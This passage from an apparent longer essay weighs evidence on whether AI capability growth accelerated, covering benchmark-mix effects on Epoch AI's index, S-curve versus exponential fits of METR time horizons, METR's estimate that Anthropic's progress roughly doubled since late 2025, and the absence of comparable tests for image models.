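In practice, swapping one plausible curve for another changes the index only slightly. The larger worry is that the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. Designers build tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of the tests added since 2024 cover math, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

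A simple example shows how this could steepen the index's trend. Suppose models gain a steady 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning. If the early benchmarks are 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning, overall scores rise by 7 points a year. If the later ones have the reverse mix, scores rise by 13. The trend becomes almost twice as steep, about the size of the break that Ho and colleagues found.

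There is some evidence for this. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so a small gain in the index's estimate of capability raises their scores more. In the math index, the one benchmark from before 2024 also has a shallower slope than the others. WeirdML, a single test with a fairly shallow slope throughout, shows no break.

The trend in METR's time horizons could have changed slope for a similar reason. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) counts 66 small software tasks among METR's original 170. The share of all tasks that models pass starts rising faster once it reaches about 25%, which is roughly when models have no small tasks left to pass.

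Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because errors compound over many steps, as they do in long image prompts. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on 20-step tasks triples, from 12% to 36%. Steady progress on single steps would then look slow while models were working through short tasks and fast once they reached longer ones. A strange result supports the idea that one curve doesn't fit both short and long tasks. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the curve becomes steeper to fit the perfect scores and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

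If this is right, the index and the time horizons are not independent evidence of a trend break. Both would have changed slope in 2024 because harder reasoning tasks had started to determine the scores.

The choice of scale matters even more when people read time horizons in hours. In one version of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If minutes measured capability in equal steps, this 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which almost nobody believes. One explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A graduate student may need an hour for a problem that would take a beginner months of study, but few would call the student a thousand times better at math.

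This conclusion doesn't follow from METR's logarithmic chart, because the update was 1.3 doublings on that scale. But Fithian's results suggest that some doublings were easier than others.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Epoch AI's math index, which covers only one subject, so a shift from knowledge tests to math tests can't explain its break. Unlike the main index, it also uses results on individual questions, although it still assumes an S-curve. Changing benchmarks could have produced some or all of the 2024 break, but the objection doesn't establish that they did. Pretraining loss can't settle the question, because it hardly reflects the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

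A better test would run models from both sides of the break on one fixed set of questions. The set would need enough easy and hard questions to cover the whole period, and the chance of a correct answer would need to rise equally sharply with ability on each one. WeirdML comes closest to this test, and its trend is a straight line. That could mean that general ability did not accelerate, or that developers sped up progress only on the skills they trained for. Giving the models tools and more attempts on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

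### Reasoning as a temporary boost

Even if models did improve faster after 2024, the change may not last. Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They treat a model's time horizon *h* as the product of two technologies:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*).

Here *b* is the ability of the base model, *r* is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and the two constants set how much each contributes. Both *b* and *r* follow S-curves over time. If reasoning starts to improve just as base models level off, the product can keep growing for years.

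The next table gives an invented example in which base models alone cannot exceed 10 minutes, and reasoning can multiply that by up to ten.

| Period | Base model (minutes) | Multiplied by reasoning | Horizon (minutes) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.8-fold |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 4.8-fold |
| 4 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 18 | 3.1-fold |
| 5 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 54 | 3.0-fold |
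| 6 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 89 | 1.6-fold |
| 7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 98 | 1.1-fold |

From period 3 to period 5, the horizon roughly triples each time, which would look like steady exponential growth on a logarithmic chart. An observer could not tell from those figures that growth was about to stop.

Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 15 record-setting AI models, the latest from November 2025. They estimated that base ability passed the midpoint of its S-curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, with a midpoint of June 2025.

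The single S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to keep errors in minutes small, and those errors depend almost entirely on the few most recent models. METR fitted its line to keep errors in the logarithm of minutes small, so GPT-2 counts as much as GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

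The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A curve passing near GPT-5 would level off at about four and a half hours or less, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out.

The version with two technologies is harder to reject because it allowed reasoning to keep improving quickly until the middle of 2026. Its first half also fits OpenAI's loss record, in which base models barely improved for years. But from February 2026 that record shows base models improving much faster, which this version did not predict. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this in principle, arguing that exponential growth would continue only if new breakthroughs arrived.

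*METR Time Horizons* also forecasts a return to slower growth, in 2026 or 2027, but for a different reason. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. If its share rises from 1% to 50%, it gets 50 times as much computing power even with a fixed total. After that, the amount can at most double unless the total grows.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

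The most direct evidence of a recent speedup comes from inside one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

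Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimates that Anthropic's progress has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models.

| Basis | Speed since October 2025 compared with before |
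|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it applies to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes the latest scores less reliable.

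METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the speedup in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers speed up.

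METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a more cautious claim about an earlier date, saying only that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

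Cotra also calculated how much faster algorithms would have to improve for the overall rate of progress to double. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Let *c* be the yearly growth from compute and *s* the yearly growth from algorithms. If *c* + *s* doubles while *c* stays the same, growth from algorithms must rise from *s* to *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much. If *c* was between half of *s* and equal to *s*, the multiple is 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

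Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of the work, so getting two to three times the output takes 4 to 9 times the work. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times the work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate is close to Cotra's figure, but it is weaker support than it seems because developers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

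### Other explanations for Anthropic's speedup

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) made this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. The 2024 break in the index came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, whose slope roughly doubled. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it doubled too. Each company's slope doubled once, so the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, to four times its original pace. Anthropic's doubling could come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from AI doing research.

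METR's figure of only 1.4 times for all developers together fits this account, though METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic had also released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so nostalgebraist's argument works only if the gain came from the scale of the training and not from reasoning itself. If Anthropic benefited late from reinforcement learning, its progress should follow a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

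A second possibility is that one unusually large model caused a jump. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Mythos used more computing power than the trend predicts, later models might return to a slower pace. The essay also says Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's version of the index.

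Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models rule this out because they continue to improve faster than the old trend, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump and a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, and found that this fitted well.

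The trend also depends on which models are included. dprkay estimates that a line through the Opus models rises by about 35 points a year, and one through the Mythos models by 27 to 29. These rates can't both continue for long, or the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos ones. Opus may be rising faster because Anthropic can train it on Mythos's outputs, in which case some of its gains come from catching up to Mythos. dprkay concludes that a doubling is probably right for recent months, but 1.5 times is closer for much of 2026.

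Hiring may also explain some of the speedup. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the report, one named it as the biggest factor and another as one of the two biggest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the speedup probably came not from more research effort but from progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up new improvements.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show large gains too, because its models are nearly as good. According to OpenAI's data, its researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold from July to November, while the number of experiments per researcher leveled off. This gives some reason for doubt, but only a weak one, because computing power may limit the number of experiments and AI could still help researchers choose better ones. OpenAI's pretraining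 loss also fell much faster in 2026, which suggests that its research was not standing still.

The public evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has accelerated since late 2025, most likely by a factor of 1.4 to 2. It is much less informative about the cause. The estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup depends on METR's judgment of evidence that nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine.

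### No equivalent test for image models

None of these studies tested image generation. Epoch AI's four measures cover text, code and math, and neither METR's tasks nor Anthropic's index involves making images.

Epoch AI's method would be hard to apply to existing image ratings. It needs four or five models to fit the first set of curves, and the longest series of OpenAI's image models on the Artificial Analysis board has only six, which would leave one or two to predict. Including other developers' models would give more data points, but the ratings would still depend on the board's prompts and voters.

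The existing scores show no clear break in the pace of progress. OpenAI's models improved at a fairly steady pace on that board. Gains in Arena's ratings and GenOlympiad's scores do accelerate, but each series has only four models. Image models also had no equivalent of text models' sudden switch to reasoning in 2024. OpenAI's image models didn't start planning a picture before drawing it until ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, so any break caused by that change would barely be visible yet.
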